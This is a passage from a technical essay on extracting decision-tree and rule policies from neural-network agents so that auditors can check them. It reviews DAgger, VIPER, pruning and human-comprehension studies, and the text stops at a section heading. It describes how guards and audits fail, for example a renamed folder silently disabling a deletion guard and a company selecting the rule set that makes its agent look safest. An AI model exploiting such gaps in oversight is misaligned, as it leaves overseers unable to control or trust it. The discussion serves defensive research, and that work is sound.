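2. The browser's working file is in the same folder, so the new rule would delete it. The program displays it next to the stored download, and the owner picks out a difference that matters: the browser is using its file. "If in use, keep" becomes an exception to the folder rule, stored with the browser's file.
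3. The draft rescued from a crash is in the folder and not in use, so the folder rule would delete it too. The program again displays the stored download for comparison. Of the four original predicates, only age separates the two files, since the draft has gone unopened for 30 days. The owner knows that age isn't the reason and supplies a new predicate, that no other copy exists. "If no other copy exists, keep" becomes a second exception to the folder rule, stored with the draft.

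The rules now read:

- Keep the file.
  - Except, if it is in the temporary folder, delete it.
    - Except, if it is in use, keep it.
    - Otherwise, if no other copy exists, keep it.

The third correction can affect only files that the folder rule would have deleted. It can't affect anything in the documents folder, and it doesn't apply to the download, because the owner can fetch another copy. The owner can be sure of this without rereading the other rules.

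The comparison protects only the stored files. If the owner had carelessly chosen age in the third step, the correction would have passed the comparison with the download, which is new. But the program would then have started to keep the old installer scrap, which it had been deleting correctly. The scrap wasn't among the stored files because nobody had corrected the program about it.

Another drawback is repetition. If the owner later adds a rule for clearing old installers out of the downloads folder, the exception for files with no other copy won't apply there until the owner adds it again. Repetition doesn't seem to have been a serious problem for GARVAN-ES1. When its developers rebuilt it with ripple-down rules, about 550 simpler rules replaced the 650, and the developers went from adding about two rules a day to ten an hour. Part of that gain may have come from already having the knowledge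 written down. Preston, Compton and colleagues describe a later version that can give several conclusions for one case, which the original could not.

A system that was easy to maintain could still be abandoned. PEIRS, a later ripple-down system in routine hospital use, added comments to about 100 of the 500 reports that a pathology laboratory issued each day. It went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send cases to it.

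### Why companies abandoned working systems

Many commercial systems ended in a similar way. For *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995), Grandon Gill followed up the first wave of them by telephone. About a third were still thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992. The usual reasons were that users never accepted the system, developers left, the handover from development to maintenance ran into trouble, or the company's priorities changed. Poor performance and failure to pay for themselves were not the usual reasons. Digital nearly had the same handover problem, but avoided it with a year of outside help.

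An unmaintained guard on an AI agent could be worse than one that has been switched off. When XCON chose the wrong part, someone in the factory found that it didn't fit and filled in a form. When an unmaintained guard lets a harmful action through, nobody reports the error until someone notices the harm, and in the meantime people may trust the agent more because it has a guard.

### Hospital alerts that stopped unnoticed

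Hospitals have had this experience with the rules that remind doctors about tests and warn them about drugs. In *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (2016), Adam Wright and colleagues investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The rule recognised the drug by an internal identifier, and it kept checking for the old identifier after someone changed it in another system. Patients with the old identifier in their records still triggered the alert, so it tailed off gradually, and nobody noticed for years.

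The second case was the only one caused by a change to the rule itself. An accidental edit disabled a reminder to test children for lead. In the third, a software upgrade set off many spurious alerts. In the fourth, an outside service that classified drugs went wrong, and an alert began suggesting antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients already taking one.

Wright's team also surveyed chief medical information officers. Of those who replied, 93 percent had seen at least one such malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year. The survey was small, and people with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer. In 2018 the same group classified 68 malfunctions and found that most had been discovered because users reported them. Alerts that fired when they shouldn't and alerts that failed to fire were both common. Failures to fire are probably more common than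 the count suggests, since doctors are less likely to notice and report a missing reminder.

A guard for the file-clearing agent would depend on identifiers too. If it blocks deletions in a folder named "Documents" and an update renames the folder, the guard stops protecting those files, even though its rules haven't changed since a reviewer approved them. Regularly checking that the guard blocks a set of forbidden actions would catch this only if the test actions pass through the same systems as real ones. In the amiodarone case, a stored test patient with the old identifier would still have triggered the alert, so the test would have missed the problem, while a test that entered a new prescription would have failed as soon as the identifier changed.

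### Retraining and re-extraction

Extracted rules go out of date for one further reason, which is that the source network itself may change. Suppose the file-clearing network is retrained with more examples like the leftover download, and the weight on "in temporary folder" rises from 4 to 4.5. A file that is in the folder but has none of the other three features used to score 4 − 4 = 0, so the agent kept it. Now it scores 0.5, so the agent deletes it. The decision changes for just one of the sixteen combinations of answers, but the exact rule takes a different form:

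before: not in use, and at least two of (in folder, .tmp name, unopened for 30 days) → delete

after: not in use, and either in the folder or both of the others → delete

An auditor who approved the first rule can't tell at a glance that the second differs from it in only one case. The change could just as easily have been dangerous, so the auditor has to review the new rule from the beginning or find a way to compare the two.

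For decision trees that test one predicate at a time, an exact comparison is cheap. A tree with 15 questions has 16 leaves, so two such trees have 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of leaves. For each pair that leads to different actions, a program checks whether any case could reach both leaves, which is impossible only if the two paths require opposite answers to some question. The pairs that survive describe every case on which the trees disagree. (This treats the predicates as independent, so some of those cases may never occur.)

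The comparison covers the rules, however, and the rules are imperfect copies. Suppose that each tree has a fidelity of 95 percent to its own network, and that retraining changed the network's output on 2 percent of cases. The trees could then disagree on as many as

5 + 5 + 2 = 12 percent

of cases. Most of what the auditor reads as changes in the agent could be errors in the extraction. It helps to keep the old network, because the auditor can then run both networks on the disputed cases and see which changes are real.

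Extracting rules from the same network twice can also produce different rules. Two extractions with 95 percent fidelity each must agree with each other on at least 90 percent of cases, but no similar guarantee applies to their structure. If .tmp names and the temporary folder always occur together, one tree might split first on the name and the next on the folder. REM-D's rule counts on the two-number puzzle also varied. Even a method whose rules make the same predictions every time, as Andrews and colleagues wanted, could give the auditor an unfamiliar rule set after each run.

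This makes it hard to maintain extracted rules by hand. If an auditor corrects a rule with a ripple-down exception, the next extraction may not contain that rule. The auditor can still use the case that prompted the correction to test any later rule set, whatever its structure. A safety property also survives retraining because it doesn't depend on the network. "Never delete files outside the temporary folder" needs no revision when a weight moves from 4 to 4.5, although its test for "outside" still has to account for changes to the computer.

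## Can people audit the extracted rules?

Someone has to read each new set of extracted rules. In experiments, people could apply short rule sets to a case almost without error, but they were worse at noticing when a model was wrong. Extracted policies are also often far larger than anything researchers have tested on readers.

Auditing rules takes more than applying them. An auditor of the file-clearing agent would have to predict what the rules do with a given file and recognise that deleting old .tmp files outside the temporary folder is dangerous. The auditor would also have to notice that no rule checks whether another copy exists, and work out what changes when someone edits a condition. Most experiments have focused on the first of these tasks, prediction.

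### Following the rules

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested 69 people on decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Data-mining experts classified cases correctly 99 percent of the time, usually in about 13 seconds. Students who had taken a data-mining course were about two seconds slower and made three times as many errors. The gap in accuracy widened on harder tasks. When they had to explain a classification, experts were right 96 percent of the time and students 83 percent. When they had to use the tree to learn about unusual cases, the figures were 89 and 64 percent. The depth of the leaf that held the answer affected speed and perceived difficulty more than the total number of leaves did.

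Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested people on lists of rules about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed attentive. The lists had up to ten lines, and each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each new concept, such as a named combination of symptoms, added about six seconds. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a list defined a concept once and then used its name, which programmers generally consider good style, than when it repeated the full definition in each rule.

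The type of question affected accuracy, but longer lists and extra concepts had no clear effect. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether changing one fact would change the answer than to predict the answer itself, and their odds of being right were about 80 percent lower. Auditors often ask this kind of question, such as what would happen to a file if it were in a different folder.

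The format of the rules matters too. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared several formats. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid so that exactly one entry applies to each case. The equivalence task resembles an auditor's job after rules are re-extracted, and it is the closest of the three to judging an edit. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues had earlier redrawn rules extracted from a neural network as tables and diagrams to see how compact they could make them, in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization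 Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (2004).

Asking people which rule format they prefer is a poor way to choose one. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, gave 231 people the policy of a simulated self-driving car as a decision tree, a program, or one of two written descriptions. All four versions came from the same tree. Participants predicted the car's actions better with the tree but rated the text as more usable.

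### Noticing mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

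People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting its output. But the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting this mistake. They stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see the weights.

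The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it came back, except among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The participants were members of the public using a pricing formula, so trained auditors reading rules might do better. Still, an auditor can easily use the third experiment's method by writing down what the agent should do in each test case before looking at the rules.

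Transparency did help the researchers themselves, who saw from the weights that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the three-bathroom apartment. Reading a model may therefore be more useful for inventing cases that could break it than for approving its decisions one at a time.

Correct predictions don't guarantee that someone has understood a model either. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict a simulated classifier's decisions from highlighted sections of a graph. The highlighting was 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent correct. Participants' accuracy fell at 70 and 55 percent, but the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy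 only when the highlighting was fully correct. If the same is true of rules, an auditor's sense of having understood them is least reliable when the rules are unfaithful.

Finding a fault is harder still when people don't know what to look for. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, in which 11 data scientists used explanation tools to look for problems in a data set. Only four mentioned the missing values, and only three mentioned the redundant features.

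Software can help people choose which rules to check first. *RuleExplorer* (2024) presents a tool that ranks a model's rules by how unusual they are. An expert who used it on loan decisions started with the top-ranked rule, which approved young, single, unemployed applicants with medium-to-low incomes. The second-ranked rule approved people with some debt and a low credit score. Two experts then examined the rest of the top 20 and attributed 16 more rules to mislabelled examples or coincidences in the data. But a dangerous rule, such as "Delete old .tmp files that are not in use", can look ordinary and might rank near the bottom.

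Another approach is to trace wrong decisions back to their source. The decision tree in *SemTree* (2026) sorts bank customers' requests using yes-or-no questions answered by a trained model called the judge. Each question had a reference answer, so a program could check every step that led to a wrong decision. In 542 of 553 wrong decisions, at least one of the judge's answers differed from the reference. A review of 122 disputed answers from the training data confirmed 83 as the judge's errors, and 14 ambiguous questions needed rewording. After the judge was retrained, accuracy rose from 84.8 to 86.2 percent. The rebuilt tree had 223 nodes instead of 309, so an auditor who had approved the old tree would have to review a substantially different one. Extracted rules don't come with reference answers, so someone would have to supply them before an auditor could use this approach.

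### How large a rule set can people check?

Trees extracted from agents range from three nodes to several thousand. Craven's elevator tree has four questions, which is about the size that people handled well in experiments. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits its trees to 32 leaves but describes one of them, for swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, as "possibly too large to interpret exactly". In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, nearly a hundred times as many as Piltaver and colleagues' largest tree had.

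A person might still be able to trace a single case through such a tree. If the tree is balanced, each case passes through only ten questions, compared with up to seven in Piltaver and colleagues' experiment. But to find a bad rule, an auditor may have to read every leaf, which would take 17 hours at one minute per leaf. To notice that no leaf covers some hazard, the auditor would also have to remember the early leaves while reading the last ones. Piltaver and colleagues caution against applying their results to large trees.

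### Readable trees over unreadable features

Even a small tree is useless to an auditor if its questions mean nothing. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, extracted a tree from an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The tree does not ask about ghosts or walls. It uses 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, named F1 to F16. One path through the tree runs as follows:

F13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81 → go right

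F7 is 0.00, which is at most 1.97 → go left

F11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08 → take action 7

Fifty people worked out the tree's action for four sets of feature values, which takes only the ability to compare numbers. Someone could get every answer right and still not know whether F13 has anything to do with a nearby ghost, so they couldn't tell whether the rule was sensible or what it left out. Turning the path into prose doesn't help, since a language model's explanation was that the agent took action 7 because F13 was above its threshold and F7 and F11 were below theirs. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack explicit meaning.

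Qian and colleagues used the same method on a game about landing a spacecraft, where the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and tilt. One path in the tree fires the main engine if the craft is falling fast enough and its rate of rotation is below a limit. An auditor can see that nothing on this path checks the tilt, and can ask what happens when the craft is on its side. But the published tree stops after three questions to keep it legible. The full tree, which they evaluated, may check the tilt further down.

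Meaningful names help readers. Participants in Piltaver and colleagues' study favored trees with meaningful names over trees with random ones by an average of 1.54 on a scale from −3 to 3. But a name can also give false reassurance. A predicate called "in temporary folder" seems clear even if it checks only the text of the path and misses junctions, so an auditor has to examine the code that computes each predicate as well as the rules.

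### Making the rules shorter

If both answers to a question in a decision tree lead to the same action, a program can remove the question without changing the policy. Pruning beyond this changes the policy.

Ringer and Tokic count how often an agent controlled by the tree visits each node, and try removing the least visited nodes first. They then run the pruned tree and measure its average reward, the score the agent earns in its task. They keep an edit only if it passes what they call a non-inferiority test, and they record each accepted edit so that an auditor can follow the changes. The reward must be at least

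min(max(previous reward − Δ, floor), original reward − Δ)

where Δ is the largest loss allowed in one edit and the floor is the lowest acceptable reward overall. Suppose the original tree scores 200, Δ is 10 and the floor is 160. The first edit must score at least 190. If it scores exactly that, the next needs only 180, and a series of small losses can take the reward down to 160. If a group of removals fails the test, the algorithm splits the group in half and tries each half separately.

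For balancing a pole on a cart, the last step reduced a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. On a harder task, landing a spacecraft, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 89.8 percent of the source network's reward. That figure fell to 52.4 percent at 116 leaves, then rose to 78.4 percent at 32.

Average reward is a weak test of safety. Suppose a branch prevents a crash once in 1,000 runs, and a crash reduces the reward by 100 points. Removing the branch lowers the average by only 0.1, far less than the permitted drop of 10. The algorithm is also likely to try removing this branch early, because the agent seldom visits it. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but their test protects only those that noticeably affect the average.

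Pruning can also hide a hazard when the tree only describes the network. If pruning removed the branch for old .tmp files outside the temporary folder, the auditor would read a reassuring rule while the network kept deleting those files.

Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves to estimate how easy their pruned trees were to understand, but didn't test this with people. There is some evidence for this measure on small trees. Across 11 trees, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with how difficult Piltaver and colleagues' participants found them. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) instead measures how much time and memory a policy needs to run, because studies with people are expensive. Neither measure accounts for whether people can tell what a tree's features mean, so a tree that uses a feature labelled "F13" could score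 the same as one that refers to ghosts.

### What else an auditor needs

Even rules that match the network closely can mislead. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a rule list can have high fidelity to a discriminatory model and still look considerably fairer than the model. Such rules would be hard to detect in practice, according to *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021).

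Rules with high average fidelity can still mislead an auditor, because their disagreements with the network can all fall on one small group. A company could extract many rule sets and give the auditor the one that makes its agent look safest.

An auditor therefore needs to be able to run the source network, ideally on inputs the company didn't choose. The auditor can then measure fidelity separately for the cases that matter most, and check whether a suspicious rule reflects the network or an extraction error. For an edited tree, the leaf-by-leaf comparison used after retraining is more reliable than asking a reader to predict what the edit changes.

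The test cases should come from people who haven't seen the rules, since the rules could steer them towards hazards the predicates already cover. These people can start from a safety property, past accidents or the worries of those affected. The computer's owner doesn't need to understand m-of-n expressions to ask for a test with a thesis chapter saved as a .tmp file, which the network would delete whatever the extracted rules said.

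## What changes when the network is an agent acting step by step?

When extracted rules control an agent, each action affects what the agent observes next, whereas misclassifying one patient doesn't change the next patient's data. One wrong action can lead to situations that the source network never encountered and the rules were never fitted to. Extraction methods for agents therefore collect examples while the rules control the agent, and some give more weight to situations where a mistake would be serious. These methods work well on small simulated control tasks, but much less well on agents that read images, track many quantities or need a long memory.

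### How small disagreements add up

Suppose a rule set agrees with its source network on 98 percent of steps, and a run lasts 200 steps. If the disagreements were independent, the chance of a run without any would be

0.98^200 ≈ 0.018

or less than 2 percent. If each disagreement had no lasting effect, the rules would differ from the network on only about four steps per run. But if the rules never got back on course after the first disagreement, they would spend an average of 152 of the 200 steps off course.

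The file-clearing agent mostly handles each file separately, but deleting one file can affect later decisions. Suppose the extracted rules wrongly delete a file that a program is using, and the program crashes. The program's other working files are then no longer in use, so the rules delete those too. The network would also delete them at that point, so the rules have perfect fidelity on the later files, even though the network would not have caused the crash.

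*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a copy errs with probability ε in the situations its source visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average in a run of T steps. Doubling the length of the run can therefore quadruple the number of mistakes. Mistakes do grow this fast in some tasks, so no better general guarantee is possible for plain copying.

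More examples from the source don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. The program kept falling off the track no matter how many laps the human drove, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the source was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its copy often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of how to get free.

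### DAgger

The same paper introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which lets the copy make mistakes and asks the source how to recover from them:

1. Run the source, record each situation and action, and train a copy on these examples.
2. Run the copy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the source what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples and train a new copy.
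5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the copy that does best in tests.

After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. The method helped much less with reading handwritten words, where each guess served only as a clue to the next letter. It raised accuracy on that task from 83.6 to 85.5 percent.

DAgger suits rule extraction because we can query the network as many times as we like. But step 2 puts an unfinished copy in control, so that step needs a simulator or another place where mistakes do no harm. For the file-clearing agent, that could be a disposable computer filled with invented files.

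DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the source can recover from a wrong action. Let u be the most loss that one wrong action can add if the source takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the copies reach. The extra loss from using the copy is then at most about uTε. If the source can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, such as deleting a thesis that has no backup, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again the T²ε of plain copying. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews later proofs that DAgger does better than plain copying when mistakes are recoverable, but not in the worst case.

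DAgger is still in common use, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard method for reducing compounding errors. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* compared about 40,000 distilled policies and found that DAgger did better than plain copying on classic control tasks and simulated robots.

### VIPER

DAgger counts every disagreement equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would cost more. Many networks that play games or control robots already estimate these costs. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the source can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual, and let V(s) be the total if it takes its own preferred action. The weight of a situation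 is the cost of the worst possible action there:

w(s) = V(s) − (the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a)

Suppose an agent earns one point for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, and 100 steps remain. While the pole is upright, a push in the wrong direction might reduce the expected total from 100 to 99, which gives a weight of 1. If the pole is about to fall, the wrong push might reduce the total from 100 to 3, which gives a weight of 97.

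VIPER collects examples as DAgger does. Before training each tree, it draws a new sample from them in proportion to their weights, so the near-fall is 97 times as likely to be drawn as the upright pole. A standard tree-learning program then fits a tree to this sample. VIPER repeats the process and keeps the tree that performs best.

Some networks give only a probability for each action. VIPER then uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q, so the weight reflects how low a probability the network assigns to an action, which may have little to do with how dangerous the action is. Even an accurate estimate of reward covers only what training rewarded. If nobody penalised the file-clearing agent for deleting personal documents, VIPER would give those files little weight.

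### High agreement, no reward

Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which agreement with the source is a poor guide to performance. The task is like a corridor, with the agent starting in the middle and 99 squares on either side. The far right square is worth 299.5 points. The second-to-last square on the left has a side door worth 300 points, and the last square on the left is a dead end worth nothing. The source walks left and takes the door. It would also head left for the door if placed anywhere to the right of the start except the far right square.

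| Policy | Agreement with the source on squares visited | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 99% | 0 |
| Always go right | 1% | 299.5 |

The policy that always goes left makes one mistake, walking past the door, and loses 300 points by it. The policy that always goes right disagrees with the source on every square but the last. Almost none of those disagreements loses any points, because the source could still turn round in time to reach the door. Only the final step to the right does, and it loses half a point. Bastani and colleagues prove that losses measured this way always add up to the difference in total reward between the copy and the source.

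However, VIPER bases each situation's weight on the worst possible action instead of the one the copy takes. In the corridor, the worst action is an impossible move, which ends the run with no reward, so nearly every square gets a weight of 300. These weights would still favour always going left. The example is a good argument for measuring how much reward a mistake loses, but the evidence for VIPER's shortcut has to come from experiments.

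### VIPER's results

The clearest result came from the video game Pong, where the source network had a perfect score of 21. The table lists the size of the smallest tree that reached each score, counting both questions and leaves.

| Pong score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

On cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a decision tree with one question and two leaves got a perfect score. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189.

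The cart-pole runs lasted only 200 steps. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) tested VIPER on a version with 500 steps and more randomness. VIPER's trees averaged 457 points out of 500 when limited to five levels of questions, and 480 when limited to eight. Trees made by a version of DAgger averaged 446 and 476 with the same limits, so VIPER's weighting made little difference for small trees on this task.

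### The toy Pong counterexample

Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree for a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The player loses if the paddle misses the ball. The agent sees five numbers: the ball's position and velocity, each in two directions, and the paddle's position. The source network averaged the maximum score of 250 steps over 50 runs. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and also played perfectly.

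Fifty runs without a loss are weak evidence that a policy never loses. By the same arithmetic as for fidelity, a policy that loses almost 6 percent of its games has a 5 percent chance of passing such a test. Bastani and colleagues therefore used Z3, a solver that either finds values that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that none exist. They described the ball's movement and the tree's choices as linear conditions, one set for each step. At the lowest speed they allowed, the ball takes at most 40 steps to cross the box and come back. If the ball always returns to the upper half within that time, the same argument applies to the next bounce, and the player never loses.

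Bastani and colleagues used Z3 to search for a starting position from which the ball would not return, and it found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The source network did not lose from this position, so the extraction had introduced the fault. The researchers had no practical way to check whether the network lost from other positions.

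They repaired the fault by hand in two alternative ways. One added a question at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the region where the tree had gone wrong. The other left the tree alone and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. They reran Z3 after each repair, and it proved in about five seconds or less that the player would never lose. Repeating the check is essential because a new question at the top of a tree can change the action in cases the editor didn't consider, much as a new rule could in XCON.

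### Policies written as programs

A decision tree can only choose among the actions or values stored in its leaves. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues instead turned a network's policy into a short program that can calculate an action from recent sensor readings. Their agent used 29 sensors to drive a car in a racing simulator.

The space of possible programs is enormous, so a person first writes a "sketch" that limits their form. The sketch used here allowed if-then choices between standard control formulas that adjust for the current error, the recent accumulated error and the rate of change. The search starts with programs that imitate the network closely. It then repeatedly runs the current program, computes what the network would have done in the situations the program reached, and looks for a similar program that matches those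 actions better. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

One resulting program controls acceleration using only two of the sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. An engineer can read the program and ask why it doesn't use the other 27 sensors.

The programs were slower than the network. A lap took them about 62 seconds on the easier track, compared with 54 for the network, and 2 minutes 39 seconds on the harder one, compared with 1 minute 50. Without examples from the program's own runs, a 12-hour search found no program that could finish a lap on either track. The search also failed without the sketch. Extraction can work better on simpler tasks. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports programs for swinging up a pendulum that performed almost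 as well as the policies they were extracted from.

Verma and colleagues also found that their programs could finish four tracks they hadn't trained on, while the network crashed on all of them. This advantage came at least partly from cautious driving, which a network can learn too. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs had generalised better simply because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with half the reward for speed. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the first training track, and most of those also completed each of the two unfamiliar tracks paired with it. Only four of 15 learned the harder training track, but all four completed both of its unfamiliar tracks.

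### Training a tree directly

Marton and colleagues measured the conversion loss, the drop in performance when researchers train one kind of model and then turn it into a tree. Their method, SYMPOL, avoids the conversion by training the tree itself on the reward.

Decision trees are hard to train through many small adjustments, as networks are, because a small change to a tree's threshold usually has no effect on its actions. SYMPOL uses ordinary yes-or-no questions to choose each action, but when it calculates how to improve the tree, it treats the answers as if they changed gradually from no to yes. A separate neural network helps estimate rewards during training but isn't part of the final policy.

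The table compares the average scores. Higher is better, so −57 beats −150.

| Task | Network | Distilled tree, 5 levels | Distilled tree, 8 levels | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −72 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |

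The distilled trees had about 60 and 292 nodes on average, and SYMPOL's had about 51. Distillation didn't reduce the score on mountain car but reduced it drastically on lunar lander, where a score of 200 counts as solving the task. SYMPOL did better there but still scored nearly 300 points below the network. Training a tree directly avoids the loss from converting a network into a tree, but the tree may still be too small for the task.

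Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, give one reason why small distilled trees do badly. They calculated the best possible trees with three levels of questions and compared them with VIPER's trees of the same depth. In one task, an agent had to cross a slippery frozen lake without falling into holes. The source often took a complicated route through the right-hand side of the lake. VIPER's tree was too small to reproduce that route, but some of its few leaves still copied the source's actions on that side, and too few were left to avoid the holes on the left. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree 0.68. But the direct method needs a complete description of the environment and can be slow. After two hours on tic-tac-toe it had reached only 0.43,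 while VIPER's tree scored 0.80.

A directly trained tree can also reveal what an agent has failed to learn. Marton and colleagues trained one to avoid lava while crossing a grid to a goal that was always in the top right corner. The agent succeeded every time, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. It got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. Retraining it with the goal and lava in random places solved the problem. Networks trained on the original grid failed in the same way, but nobody could see this by reading them.

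Like other models built to be readable from the start, though, SYMPOL's trees can't explain a network that already exists.

### Where extraction works today

Extraction works best when a few meaningful numbers describe the situation. On simple control tasks, most of Ringer and Tokic's unpruned trees, with up to 1,024 leaves, performed about as well as their networks. On one version of lunar lander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. The far smaller trees in Marton and colleagues' experiments did badly on the same task, so the extra leaves probably help.

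Trees of that size scored well below the networks on the harder simulated robots. On half-cheetah, the tree scored 5,023 compared with the network's 8,898, and on a walking robot it scored 1,815 compared with 3,917. VIPER's half-cheetah tree had come much closer to its network's score, but it had almost five times as many leaves and copied a weaker network.

The number of quantities the agent observes seems to matter most. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* found that small distilled policies almost always matched the original policy on classic control tasks, but on average fell well short on simulated robots and Atari video games. Some solved Pong, where the agent observed 20 numbers, but none solved the submarine game Seaquest, where it observed 180. Decision trees distilled from several agents acting together are larger still, with about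 1,800 questions per agent in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026).

Image inputs cause problems even when the extracted tree plays well. VIPER's source network for Pong took the screen as input, but the tree took seven numbers, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Another program had to extract those numbers from the image, and its errors wouldn't show up in the tree. Qian and colleagues avoided designing such numbers by hand, but their Atari trees tested features with no clear meaning. In two of the games, one agent took the same action at every step of its recorded runs, so its extracted tree was a single leaf. That tree matches the recordings perfectly but doesn't show whether the agent would ever act differently.

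Long memory is difficult too. The trees in these experiments had no memory of their own, and Verma and colleagues' programs could add up only the last five readings of a sensor. Suppose the owner tells a more capable file-clearing agent on Monday to leave a folder alone. A tree that reads only the current file's properties can't follow that instruction on Friday. Someone would have to add a predicate for whether the owner has protected the folder, and a program to keep its value up to date.

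## If the extracted rules are proved safe, is the agent safe?

Proving the extracted rules safe does not show that the agent is safe if the network still chooses the actions, because the network may act differently from the rules in the case that matters. Researchers have tried to address this by testing whether the network is as safe as its rules, letting the rules act in its place, or letting the rules override it. Testing gives evidence but no guarantee. The other two approaches can guarantee safety, but only with an accurate model of the environment.

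### The gap between the rules and the network

The file-clearing agent's short rule provably never deletes anything outside the temporary folder, but the network that it describes deletes the thesis chapter anyway.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* that a safety proof for a simpler program doesn't automatically extend to the network, because the network may do things that the program doesn't capture. The proof does extend if the rules match the network on every possible input, as the exact rules from *NN2Rules* do.

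High fidelity helps less than one might expect. Suppose that the rules and the network disagree on a share ε of steps, and that a run lasts H steps. A run goes the same way under both until their first disagreement, and the chance of any disagreement is at most Hε. If the rules fail in a share p of runs, the network therefore fails in at most

p + Hε

With a fidelity of 97.9 percent and runs of 200 steps, Hε is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so a limit of 4.2 is useless. To reduce Hε to 0.005, the rules would have to match the network on 99.9975 percent of steps.

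### Testing the network as well

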